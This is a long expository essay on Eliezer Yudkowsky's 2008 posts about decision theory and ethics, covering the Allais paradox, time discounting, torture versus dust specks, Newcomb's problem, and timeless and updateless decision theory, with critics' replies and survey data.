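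By Allais's own standard, a rational person has consistent goals and uses suitable means to reach them. This requires ordering the options, using objective probabilities correctly, and never choosing an option when another gives a better chance of reaching every level of winnings. It doesn't require independence. Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably care about the spread of possible results as well as their average, and that this concern is strongest when one option is safe.

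The most famous of Allais's subjects was the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms Allais was attacking. At first Savage made the choices his axioms forbid. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, saw that within each pair the options differed on only 11 of them, and decided that he had made a mistake. Yudkowsky's second pair can be rewritten the same way. Tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, ticket 34 pays $24,000 under 2A and nothing under 2B, and tickets 1 to 33 pay $3,000 more under 2B. If the ticket drawn is one of the first 34, the choice is the same as between 1A and 1B. By Savage's reasoning, the other 66 tickets should therefore make no difference. Allais's answer was that such tickets change how risky the whole gamble is, and Yudkowsky's posts don't contain an argument that would persuade someone who still thinks so after seeing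 the gambles laid out as tickets.

### Discounting the future

*Against Discount Rates* applies the demand for consistency to choices over time. Yudkowsky argued against pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. He did not object to discounting for inflation, the returns available on other investments, or the chance that a disaster destroys the benefit first.

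Many ways of discounting produce reversals like the one in the Allais game, but triggered by the passage of time rather than a die roll. Suppose a person divides the value of a benefit by one plus the number of years until it arrives. In 2008 they compare $100 in 2010 with $140 in 2011. They value the $100 at 100/3 ≈ 33 and the $140 at 140/4 = 35, so they choose to wait. By 2009 the values are 100/2 = 50 and 140/3 ≈ 47, so they prefer the earlier payment. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a person might pay a dollar in 2008 to get the later option and another dollar in 2009 to undo it. The reply from foresight applies here too, since someone who expects to change their mind has no reason to pay the first dollar.

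Exponential discounting avoids the problem because each year's delay multiplies the value by the same factor. With a factor of 0.95, the value of the later $140 relative to the earlier $100 is 133 to 100, whether the person compares them in 2008 or 2009. Yudkowsky claimed that every other curve leads to reversals. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argued more precisely that reversals depend on whether the person attaches weights to dates or to delays. Someone who gives 2010 a weight of 0.9 and 2011 a weight of 0.5, and keeps those weights over time, never reverses a preference, although the curve isn't exponential. Weights have to be exponential to prevent reversals only if they depend on the distance from the present.

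Consistency therefore can't rule out a steady 5% discount, and Yudkowsky argued against it on moral grounds. He thought it was discrimination to treat a poor family's clean water as 5% more important in 2008 than a similar family's in 2009. He also calculated that, at this rate, sparing one person from torture today would be worth the torture of 168 people a century later, and that saving Giordano Bruno, the Italian philosopher burned at the stake in 1600, would justify burning 1,226,786,652 people alive in 2008.

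Both figures are correct for a yearly discount factor of 0.95, since 0.95^−100 ≈ 168.9 and 0.95^−408 ≈ 1.227 billion. But if this year matters 5% more than the next, the factor should be 1/1.05, or about 0.952. The figure for a century then falls to about 131 people and the figure for Bruno to about 442 million, which are hardly easier to accept.

The Bruno example needs the extra assumption that someone who discounts the future cares more about people the further back they lived. Such a person has to value Bruno above a billion living people. But a person might discount in both directions, caring less about 1600 as well as about 2416, and so avoid that conclusion. Both people would make the same choices, since nobody can change the past.

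The same assumption underlies an argument that Yudkowsky credited to Shulman and said had prompted the post. An AI with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend all its resources on attempting time travel, perhaps by searching for wormholes into the past. At a factor of 0.95, a one-in-a-billion chance of helping someone in 1600 is worth more than helping someone in 2008 for certain, and earlier dates are worth more still. An AI that also discounted the past would have no such incentive, and neither would one with a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can be worth.

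Yudkowsky also criticised would-be AI designers who avoided the mathematics of an infinite future by having the machine ignore everything more than a thousand years away. Such a machine would be willing to take an action that made the galaxy explode in 1,001 years. If its horizon moved forward with the calendar, it would try to stop the explosion two years later, once the date was within range. If the horizon were a fixed date, its preferences would not change.

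### Partiality and market rates

Moral philosophers mostly side with Yudkowsky on pure time preference. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* notes this broad agreement but argues against it. Delta is the part of an economist's discount rate that reflects time alone. The standard formula, named after Frank Ramsey, adds a second part because people in a richer future would gain less from an extra dollar. Mogensen defends a positive delta as a form of partiality. Just as parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, one generation may care more about the next than about distant descendants.

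Partiality answers the charge of discrimination better than an appeal to impatience does, because it doesn't imply that the later family matters less in itself. People in 2108 would be equally entitled to favour their own children. Partiality also gives no reason to prefer Bruno to a billion people alive today. But it makes the weights depend on who is choosing, so unless the weights fall at a constant rate, successive generations will disagree about how to divide resources between the same two future dates.

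Readers who defended the 5% discount rate pointed to interest rates. If people demand $1.05 next year in return for $1 now, this seems to show how much less they value next year. But a market rate also reflects risk and expected growth, which Yudkowsky had set aside. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons economists have given for tying discount rates to market rates, and thinks philosophers have successfully criticised three but misunderstood the fourth.

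### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-blogger, replied in the comments and in a post of his own. He thought people's behaviour showed, without any need for a time machine, how little they care about other times. The living can't give the dead better experiences, but they could remember and revere them, as many of the dead wanted, and mostly they don't. Hanson accepted that people at different times want resources to go to different places, and proposed deals in which people in the present invest for those in the future, who agree to honour them in return.

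Future people can't sign an agreement, and the investors will be dead before anyone can break it. But some trade across generations happens without a contract. Cowen (2007) describes a common view among economists that the problem largely solves itself, because people care about their children and grandchildren and because markets let them trade in durable assets. A landowner who looks after a forest can sell it to a younger buyer, who can later sell it to someone younger still.

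*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a later LessWrong post, quotes a passage in which Hanson pushed the point about behaviour much further. At a 2% annual return, money invested for 12,000 years grows by a factor of about 10^103. Even with only a one in a thousand chance that the recipients exist and get the money, the expected return is a googol (10^100) to one. Hardly anyone is eager to invest this way. Hanson asked how people could claim to care about the distant future at all, or call it moral to care about future people almost as much as about those alive now.

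Commenters disputed the one-in-a-thousand estimate because a fund has to survive every year, so the risk compounds just as the return does. One of them calculated that with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, the chance of lasting 12,000 years is about 4 × 10^−53. Growth would still outweigh this risk, leaving an expected return of more than 10^50 to one. The essayist Gwern used a much harsher estimate, that 99% of organisations disappear each century, which gives a survival chance of 10^−240 and makes the investment worthless. He pointed to the Islamic world's perpetual charities, few of which survive, and to a Michigan businessman's estate that lost about 75% of its real value over almost a century in which the American economy grew.

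The economist Philip Trammell replied that many charities can fail together for a shared reason, so a long list of closures is compatible with a fairly low yearly risk. The result depends almost entirely on whether the yearly risk of losing the fund is above or below roughly 2%, and nobody has 12,000 years of records to check. Hanson's inference about what people care about has the same weakness, because someone who expects a government or a dishonest trustee to take the money can care deeply about people 12,000 years from now and still decline to invest for them.

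## Adding up harms and lives

The day after the last Allais post, Yudkowsky wrote about lives instead of money in *Circular Altruism*. He imagined a disease or a war that is killing people, with enough resources for only one of two plans. One plan saves 400 lives for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky claimed that most people choose the certain 400, and he called this foolish because the gamble saves 450 people on average. Each additional dollar is worth less than the one before, but he held that the 500th life saved is worth as much as the first, and that the plan that saves more lives on average is therefore better.

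Yudkowsky then described the choice in terms of deaths: either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. He wrote that most people prefer the gamble when the choice is put this way. The two descriptions match only if exactly 500 people are at risk, which the first description doesn't state. His advice under either description was to ignore how the options feel and "shut up and multiply".

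### The same gamble described twice

Yudkowsky gave no source for these majorities, but *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reported a similar reversal. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When another 155 students chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance of no deaths, 78% took the gamble.

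Every option in that experiment saves 200 people on average, so either choice is reasonable by itself and only the switch is inconsistent. Yudkowsky's gamble saves 50 more people on average than the certain option, so by his reasoning choosing the certain 400 is already a mistake. Another result in the same paper is closer to his claim. Most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, although the gamble loses 80 lives on average. When Tversky and Kahneman divided both chances by ten, most respondents preferred the option with the smaller expected loss, the same kind of reversal as in the Allais Paradox.

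The reversal also appears in the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, where respondents from 42 countries answered this question. When the question described lives saved, 66% chose the certain option, but when it described deaths, 63% chose the gamble.

Whether the switch is irrational depends on how people read the numbers. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports an experiment in which 64% of participants took "200" or "400" to mean "at least" that many. Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so these participants had a reason to switch. Those who read the numbers as exact showed no framing effect. Yudkowsky's wording is also ambiguous, since "save 400 lives" leaves open what happens to the other 100. A reader who thinks more than 50 of them will also survive should choose the certain option.

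Ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain the framing effect, though. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, 24% gambled when the question described gains and 48% when it described losses. When the question spelled out every outcome, the figures were 25% and 35%.

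Several commenters noted that even with exact numbers, the certain option could be right if the 500 are the last people alive, because a 10% chance of extinction may matter more than 50 extra lives. Yudkowsky's assumption that each life saved counts equally is more plausible when the 500 are a small part of a large population.

### From torture to dust specks

In an earlier post, Yudkowsky had asked readers to compare 50 years of torture for one person with a dust speck in the eye for each of an enormous number of people. Each speck irritates for a fraction of a second and has no further effects. Most readers preferred the specks, and many were indignant that anyone would choose the torture. *Circular Altruism* sets the number of specks at a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and argues that the specks are worse. The argument has three premises:

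1. At every point between 50 years of torture and a dust speck, a slightly smaller harm to a googol times as many people is worse.
2. "Worse than" is transitive, so if every step in a chain makes things worse, the end of the chain is worse than the start.
3. A googolplex of people is enough to get from the torture to the specks in such steps.

Yudkowsky first compared torturing one person for 50 years with torturing a googol people for one second less than 50 years each. Almost everyone would say the second is worse. He then shortened the torture slightly again and multiplied the number of victims by another googol.

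The third premise is safe. A googolplex is 10^(10^100), the product of 10^98 googols, so it allows 10^98 steps that each multiply the number of victims by a googol. Fifty years contains about 1.6 billion seconds, so removing one second per step would reduce the torture to a single second in about 1.6 billion steps. Another billion steps could soften that second until it was no worse than a speck. The number of victims would then have about 260 billion zeros, far fewer than the googol zeros in a googolplex.

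Someone who accepts every step and still prefers the specks has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared such a person to someone driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, who may enjoy the trip but isn't getting anywhere. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same argument with hot water. Boiling 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse than boiling one person at 200, and so on down to a temperature that is only mildly uncomfortable.

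### Harms that may not add up

Most critics in the comments disputed the first premise. They said that torture destroys a life and a speck doesn't, so the two can't be measured on the same scale. One commenter compared taking a millilitre of water a day from each of 100,000 people with taking ten litres a day from one person. The 100,000 people lose more water in total, but only the one person suffers. The example works because losing a millilitre harms nobody, whereas Yudkowsky stipulated that a speck is slightly bad. Anyone who thinks a speck is harmless can replace it with a stubbed toe.

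Paul Gowder, a legal scholar and political philosopher, objected to adding harms across different people. He wrote that slapping one person 100 times is a beating, while slapping 100 people once each is a series of slaps. That is true, but Yudkowsky's argument never treats the two as equal. Each step compares two nearly identical harms suffered by different numbers of people. Gowder denied that any number of specks in different people's eyes could add up to one stubbed toe, but he agreed that some number of unwilling nipple piercings would add up to 50 years of torture. If he was right about both, somewhere between a piercing and a speck there is a small reduction in pain that no increase in the number of people can make up for.

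Other commenters suggested that the total badness of many specks approaches a limit. Suppose the first victim of a harm counts in full, the next counts half, the next a quarter, and so on. Any number of victims then counts for less than two. If the torture has a badness of 1,000,000 and a speck has a badness of 1, a googolplex of specks has a badness of just under 2, far less than the torture.

But the first premise now fails at the second step. If each step lowers the badness for each victim by 1, then after the first step a googol people each suffer a harm of 999,999, for a total of about 1,999,998. After the second, a googol times as many people each suffer a harm of 999,998, for a total of about 1,999,996. Torturing 10^200 people would therefore be slightly better than torturing 10^100 people for a moment longer, which few people would accept.

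Weights that fall more slowly would move the failure further along the chain, which makes the view easier to defend. Even the first step involves more people than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone whose weights fall slowly enough can agree with Yudkowsky about every rescue that could really happen and disagree only about unimaginably large numbers. The remaining objection is that the badness of one person's pain depends on how many others are in pain, however far away.

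### Denying transitivity

The American philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels accepted the small steps but rejected the conclusion. In the 1990s they used similar chains to argue that "worse than" is not transitive. Temkin argued that different considerations matter in different comparisons. The number of people suffering matters a great deal when comparing two similar pains, but only severity matters when comparing torture with a speck. Each judgement can then be correct even though together they form a circle.

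Yudkowsky answered that circular preferences may feel noble but don't help feed the hungry or heal the sick. An agent with such preferences is also open to a money pump, although the reply from foresight applies here as it did to the Allais choices. Bentham's Bulldog offers an argument that doesn't involve trades. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Compare a world made up of A and B with one made up of B and C. If we match A with B, and B with C, the first world is better in both parts. If we instead match B with B, and A with C, the second world is better, because the Bs are equal and C is better than A. Temkin could reply that this assumes each part has the same value whatever it is compared with, which he denied.

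Bentham's Bulldog credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with a point that is harder to answer, which involves comparing each pain in the chain directly with the original torture. Enough people suffering a pain near the top of the chain would be worse than the torture, but according to Temkin, no number of people suffering the pain at the bottom would be. So somewhere in the chain there are two almost identical pains, only one of which could outweigh the torture if enough people suffered it. This follows without transitivity, so giving up transitivity doesn't remove the sharp line that made the threshold view hard to believe.

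A defender might say that the line is vague, like the point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains one by one. But the only reason to think that a heap is still a heap after losing a grain is that a grain is so small. In Yudkowsky's chain, each step also adds a huge number of victims, which is a separate reason to think that it makes things worse.

### Gowder's challenge and Yudkowsky's reply

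Gowder also asked how the principle of maximising welfare could overturn a strong intuition about a case such as the torture, if the best support for the principle comes from intuitions about other cases. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky agreed that people have nothing but intuitions to argue from, and said that deleting them all would leave a rock. But he argued that people also have intuitions about how to settle conflicts between intuitions, and can discover that some of their first reactions come from a faulty process.

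Yudkowsky's main example was scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond to a problem in much the same way whatever its size. He cited findings that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than just one, and no more to save 50,000 lives than 5,000. He also quoted the psychologist Paul Slovic's account of an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the target sum was the same. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to conclude that each child is worth less because of the others. Someone who gives $20 to each of five efforts that each save 5,000 lives has saved 25,000 people, when $100 for one larger effort might have saved 50,000. If they want to save more lives, they have done worse by their own standard.

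These studies are a good reason to distrust any feeling about how bad a googolplex of specks would be. They are weaker evidence that specks can outweigh torture, because they vary the number of beneficiaries and not the kind of harm. They show that people judge quantities badly, but Gowder could judge them perfectly and still think that no number of specks outweighs torture.

Yudkowsky also argued against putting torture in a higher tier, where no amount of lower-tier harm could outweigh it. Almost any action slightly changes the probability of something terrible. If the higher tier had strict priority, those tiny changes would decide every choice, and nobody would ever have a reason to think about dust specks. He credited the computer scientist Peter Norvig with a similar point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction.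 If that law had strict priority, the other two laws would never affect the robots' behaviour.

The argument succeeds against strict tiers. A defender of tiers could ignore any risk below some cut-off, but if a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, they will kill one person on average. The argument fails against a total that approaches a limit, because specks still affect some decisions. With the halving weights above, enough specks outweigh any chance of torture below two in a million.

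Yudkowsky also complained that Gowder hadn't defined utilitarianism. He listed seven claims that the word might cover and gave his view of each:

| Claim | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right | Unsure about the phrasing |
| 2. Praiseworthy actions depend on justifiable expectations of good consequences | True, but nobody should worry about being praiseworthy |
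| 3. A 50% chance of something bad counts exactly half as much as the bad thing itself | Accepts |
| 4. Virtuous actions always maximise expected utility under some utility function | Rejects |
| 5. Two harmful events are worse than one | Accepts |
| 6. The same harm to two separate people is exactly twice as bad as to one | Accepts |
| 7. For any two harms, some tiny chance of the much worse one is preferable to the certainty of the other | Accepts |

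Claims 3, 6 and 7 are enough to reach his conclusion without a chain of small steps. By claim 7, some small chance p of torture is better than the certainty of a speck. By claim 3, that chance is p times as bad as the torture, so a speck is more than p times as bad as the torture. By claim 6, 1/p specks are then worse than the torture.

A believer in strict tiers rejects claim 7, and Yudkowsky gave a good argument against that view. Someone who thinks the total approaches a limit rejects claim 6. His only objection to this second view was that saving one life is worth the same however many other people exist, near or far.

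Bentham's Bulldog adapts an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer that relies on a similar thought. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than a one-in-N chance of preventing a single torture, if N is large enough. If N distant galaxies face the same choice, and what happens in one makes no difference to the others, it is better to spare the toes in all of them, even though the alternative would prevent one torture on average. (There is about a 37% chance that the alternative would prevent none, but with ten times as many galaxies that chance is about 1 in 22,000.) It is hard to believe that distant strangers affect how bad a stubbed toe is. But this is still an intuition, as Gowder said, and someone who finds the conclusion about torture even harder to believe can consistently reject the intuition instead.

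### The book version

Yudkowsky toned down the example when he revised the post for *Rationality: A-Z*. The book version, *Feeling Moral*, keeps the slogan and both descriptions of the choice between 400 and 500 lives, but drops the small steps and the drive from San Jose. It replaces the torture with an attack by sadistic mutant sharks and the specks with hiccups. The book's text of *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* likewise refers to "trivial inconveniences" and "one atrocity".

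*Feeling Moral* replaces the chain with the claim that anyone who gives hiccups any negative value must accept that some number of them would rival the shark attack, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence". This is wrong as stated, because an agent that puts a limit on the total badness of hiccups can still have a utility function and maximise its expected value, and no series of trades will pump money out of it. The original post had the better argument, because the chain shows that the preference for specks conflicts with other judgements that most readers already accept.

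The revision adds more realistic choices. A fundraiser could spend $700,000 on one bone marrow transplant, or on mosquito nets that prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at about $3,500 per death prevented. Both options save lives, so a person can reject Yudkowsky's conclusion about specks and still buy the nets.

### A daughter among the 500

*Something to Protect* returns to the choice between saving 400 people for certain and gambling to save all 500. Suppose a parent knows that their daughter is one of the 500, but not whether she would be among the 400. The certain plan gives her an 80% chance of survival and the gamble gives her 90%, so the parent has a strong reason to gamble. Yudkowsky suggested that an altruist should make the same choice, because everyone in the group is somebody's son or daughter.

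This is a better argument for the gamble than comparing 450 with 400, because each of the 500 has a better chance under the gamble, so there is no need to add up different people's lives. It is also a reply to the commenters who would gamble only if they faced the choice many times, since the daughter's chances are better even if the choice is made only once. But it doesn't support the verdict on torture and specks, where one person suffers terribly so that others can avoid a moment's irritation.

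The argument also depends on nobody knowing who the 400 are. A commenter on *Circular Altruism* imagined the last lifeboat on the Titanic, which can leave safely with 40 people, or take ten more and have a one-in-ten chance of sinking. The gamble again saves more people on average, 45 against 40, but a parent whose daughter is already in the boat would want it to leave. Taking the other ten lowers the chances of 40 people by 10 percentage points and raises the chances of ten people by 90, so anyone who thinks the boat should wait has to multiply each change by the number of people it affects.

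Yudkowsky was more interested in what the parent might learn. Some people think being rational means choosing only methods that are certain to work, and a parent who is proud of this idea will save the 400. A parent who cares more about the daughter than about being rational may notice that the certain option gives her a worse chance, and conclude that they had misunderstood rationality. Yudkowsky believed that people master rationality only when they need it for something that matters more to them. As evidence, he said that believing he ought to be rational had taken him only so far, and that he began to improve further once he had something terribly important to do.

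One life story can't establish this, and desperation often makes people's judgement worse, as when the parents of a dying child pay for a useless cure. A commenter objected that anyone who values something above rationality will abandon rationality whenever the two conflict. In the daughter's case they don't conflict, because the parent can work out that 90% is better than 80%. A parent who couldn't work that out would learn nothing from caring about her more. Yudkowsky admitted that people need quite a bit of rationality before they can start to learn it this way.

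## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories that followed

In the last of the January posts, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky described a game in which a superintelligence called Omega puts two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). Omega put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and its predictions have been right in all 100 games observed so far.

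The problem comes from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Laboratory in California, who never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. He found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), whose co-author Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken only box B because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

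| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that Omega has already left, so nothing the person does can change what is in box B. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B.

The argument for one box uses expected value. Let p be the chance that Omega predicts correctly, whichever choice the person makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000p. Two-boxing has an expected value of

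1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

One-boxing pays more on average when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, where p is the predictor's accuracy, so p must be above 50.05%. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

The two arguments use different probabilities that box B is full. The second uses the probability given the person's choice, as evidential decision theory requires. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Since the choice doesn't affect the contents of the box, a causal decision theorist uses the same probability c of a full box for both options. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000c and two-boxing $1,000,000c + $1,000, so two-boxing is better for any value of c.

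### The case for one box

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no decisive criticism of causal decision theory. He explained that he had looked for an alternative mainly because he thought rational agents should win. Earlier that month he had called probability theory a law, but he now wrote that Bayesian reasoning would have to be abandoned if its choices systematically earned less than those of some alternative.

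Two-boxers often answer that Omega rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky agreed that a powerful being could reward people for having a particular gene, or for picking an option because it comes last in the alphabet. But Omega rewards anyone it expects to take only box B, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky added that a rational person should never envy someone else's "mere choices", because they can make the same choices themselves. Envying someone's genes still makes sense.

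His next argument came from his work on self-modifying AI. Even causal decision theorists agree that a person who can commit to one-boxing before Omega examines them should do so, because the commitment causes Omega to fill the box. An AI that can rewrite its own code can easily make such a commitment, so a two-boxing AI that foresaw the problem would rewrite itself to one-box.

Yudkowsky also raised the stakes, as he had the day before in *Something to Protect*. In his example, the reader's daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. Box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He asked whether the reader would still want to make the "reasonable" choice. If Omega is 99% accurate and the serums work independently, daughters of one-boxers survive about 95% of the time and daughters of two-boxers about 29%. Higher stakes give a parent more reason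 to choose correctly, but they don't show which choice is correct. They also make one-boxing more painful if box B is empty, since leaving box A behind then cuts the daughter's chance of survival from 28% to 10%.

### "Not up for grabs"

Yudkowsky compared two-boxers to people who change their goals to protect a theory. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that agents must have bounded utility functions to avoid Dutch books made up of infinitely many bets. Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He wanted to live without limit. He said there was no finite number of years N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years.

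He claimed that this preference proves his utility function is unbounded, but a bounded function can produce the same preference. Suppose every finite life has a utility below 1, with longer lives worth more, and living forever has a utility of 2. The first gamble is then always worth less than 0.81 and the second more than 1.6. The proof needs the further assumption that the value of a finite life gets arbitrarily close to that of an eternal one as the finite life gets longer.

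Unbounded utility also has a problem that he didn't mention in the post. If a stranger asks for a small payment and promises a large enough reward, an agent with unbounded utility should pay even if the promise is almost certainly false. Gwern lists McGee among several writers who have proposed an upper bound on value, which removes this problem.

The remark also fits awkwardly with the Allais posts, where Yudkowsky had used a money pump to argue that people should change their preferences. A person who likes certainty could have replied that this preference wasn't up for grabs either. His best answer is the one he gave in those posts, that utilities attach to outcomes and not to certainty itself, but his critics disputed that claim.

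### Rachel and Irene

Yudkowsky quoted a reply to his argument from *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, a 1999 book by the philosopher James Joyce. In Joyce's version, a psychologist puts $1,000,000 in the accounts of people who seem likely to refuse an offer of $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice.

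Their options do differ, since Irene chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum, while Rachel chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the larger. If Rachel could swap places with Irene, she would take the $1,001,000. Yudkowsky answered that their options differ only because of what each woman was going to choose, so Rachel really is envying Irene's choice.

Both descriptions are accurate, because "choice" can mean a disposition or an act. Causal decision theorists agree that a disposition to one-box is better to have before Omega makes its prediction, but they deny that this makes one-boxing the better act once the boxes are on the ground. The argument about the self-modifying AI supports only the disposition, and less broadly than Yudkowsky wanted. An AI that rewrites itself on Tuesday for causal reasons has no reason to one-box in a game for which Omega examined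 it on Monday.

Some philosophers think decision theory should evaluate dispositions. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, discusses Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which ranks decision theories by how well they bring about what matters. Applied to dispositions, it favours one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. Many one-boxers wouldn't go that far, because the chooser would be leaving $1,000 behind despite seeing that the million is already there.

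### Was two-boxing the consensus?

Yudkowsky described two-boxing as the dominant consensus in modern decision theory. The 2009 PhilPapers survey, the first large survey of professional philosophers, found a clear majority for two-boxing among decision theorists, but not a consensus. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a 2013 post, reports that 19 of 31 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. Among all 931 faculty members, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and the rest gave another answer.

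In the 2020 survey, two-boxing had more support among specialists than among respondents overall. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives 39% for two boxes and 31% for one among the 1,071 philosophers who answered. According to the PhilPeople page, the headline figures should not be compared with those from 2009 because the surveys covered different populations.

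LessWrong readers leaned the other way, with 61% choosing one box and 7% choosing two in a 2012 survey of the site. The 2013 post suggests that this may partly reflect one-sided teaching, since nearly every LessWrong post on the subject argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Specialists may have been similarly influenced by their teachers, so neither majority is very strong evidence about the right answer.

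### Omega tosses a coin

Yudkowsky wrote in January 2008 that he had already worked out a decision theory that recommends one-boxing, but had set it aside because writing it up would take a small book. He knew the usual complaint that it is easy to argue for one-boxing but hard to construct a good theory that recommends it. The post announced his theory without presenting it, and LessWrong readers went on to work on the problem without having seen it.

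In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the site, published *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays them $10,000, but only if it predicts that they would have handed over the $100 after tails. The question is whether the person should pay, given that the coin has landed tails, Omega is completely honest, and they will never meet it again.

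Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses $100. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem expects to find a million dollars, but here the person knows that the reward will never come, so evidential decision theory is no longer consistent with the advice to be the kind of person who wins. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both agree to the deal before the toss but refuse to pay after seeing tails.

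One commenter imagined a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If q is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is better only if 4,950(1 − q) > 10,000q, so q has to be below about 33%. Others answered that Nesov stipulated that Omega has appeared, and that nobody has any reason to expect No-mega. Their reply is reasonable, but it shows that the value of a disposition depends on which predictors an agent is likely to meet.

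### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky summarised his own theory that August in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation happens.

He explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. In a standard causal model, someone who knows exactly how each calculator is built and set up should learn nothing more about one from seeing what the other displays. But anyone who sees 56,088 on Mars will expect 56,088 on Venus, even though neither calculator affects the other. The model leaves out the answer to the multiplication, which the observer hadn't worked out. Yudkowsky therefore added the unknown results of computations to the causal model, as if they were causes.

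In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision is such a result. It determines what the agent does and, if Omega predicts by working through the same reasoning, what Omega predicts. The agent traces the effects of each possible result through the model and picks the result with the best effects. Box B is full if the result is "one box" and empty if it is "two boxes", so the agent takes one box.

Timeless decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in the "smoking lesion" problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist seems to have a reason not to smoke, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Under timeless decision theory, the agent can smoke, because their decision doesn't determine whether they have the lesion.

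Yudkowsky claimed that timeless decision theory solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, but admitted that he couldn't yet say how to build the causal models in general. A commenter found another gap, using a game between two AIs. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The opponent uses timeless decision theory and assigns a 50% probability to facing another AI like itself. Its expected score is 2.5 if it cooperates, because an AI like itself will cooperate too, and 1 if it defects. So it cooperates, and someone who enters a causal AI, which defects, gets 6 points instead of the 5 they would get by entering a timeless one. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was meant for problems where the payoff depends on the decision and not on the algorithm behind it, and that the opponents might defect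 to discourage such entries. He listed the question of who moves first in such negotiations as unsolved.

### Updateless decision theory

Counterfactual mugging was another difficulty, because an agent that treats the result of the coin toss as known sees no benefit in paying. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, proposed a solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also in August 2009. He wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon.

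Dai treated the agent as a program that receives an input, such as "the coin landed tails", and returns an output, such as "pay". The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program somewhere inside it. The agent considers how every world it cares about would turn out if its program returned each possible output. It keeps the original probabilities of those worlds, even for worlds that its observations seem to rule out. Suppose the agent starts with $100. Paying leaves it with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. It pays, because refusing would leave it with $100 either way.

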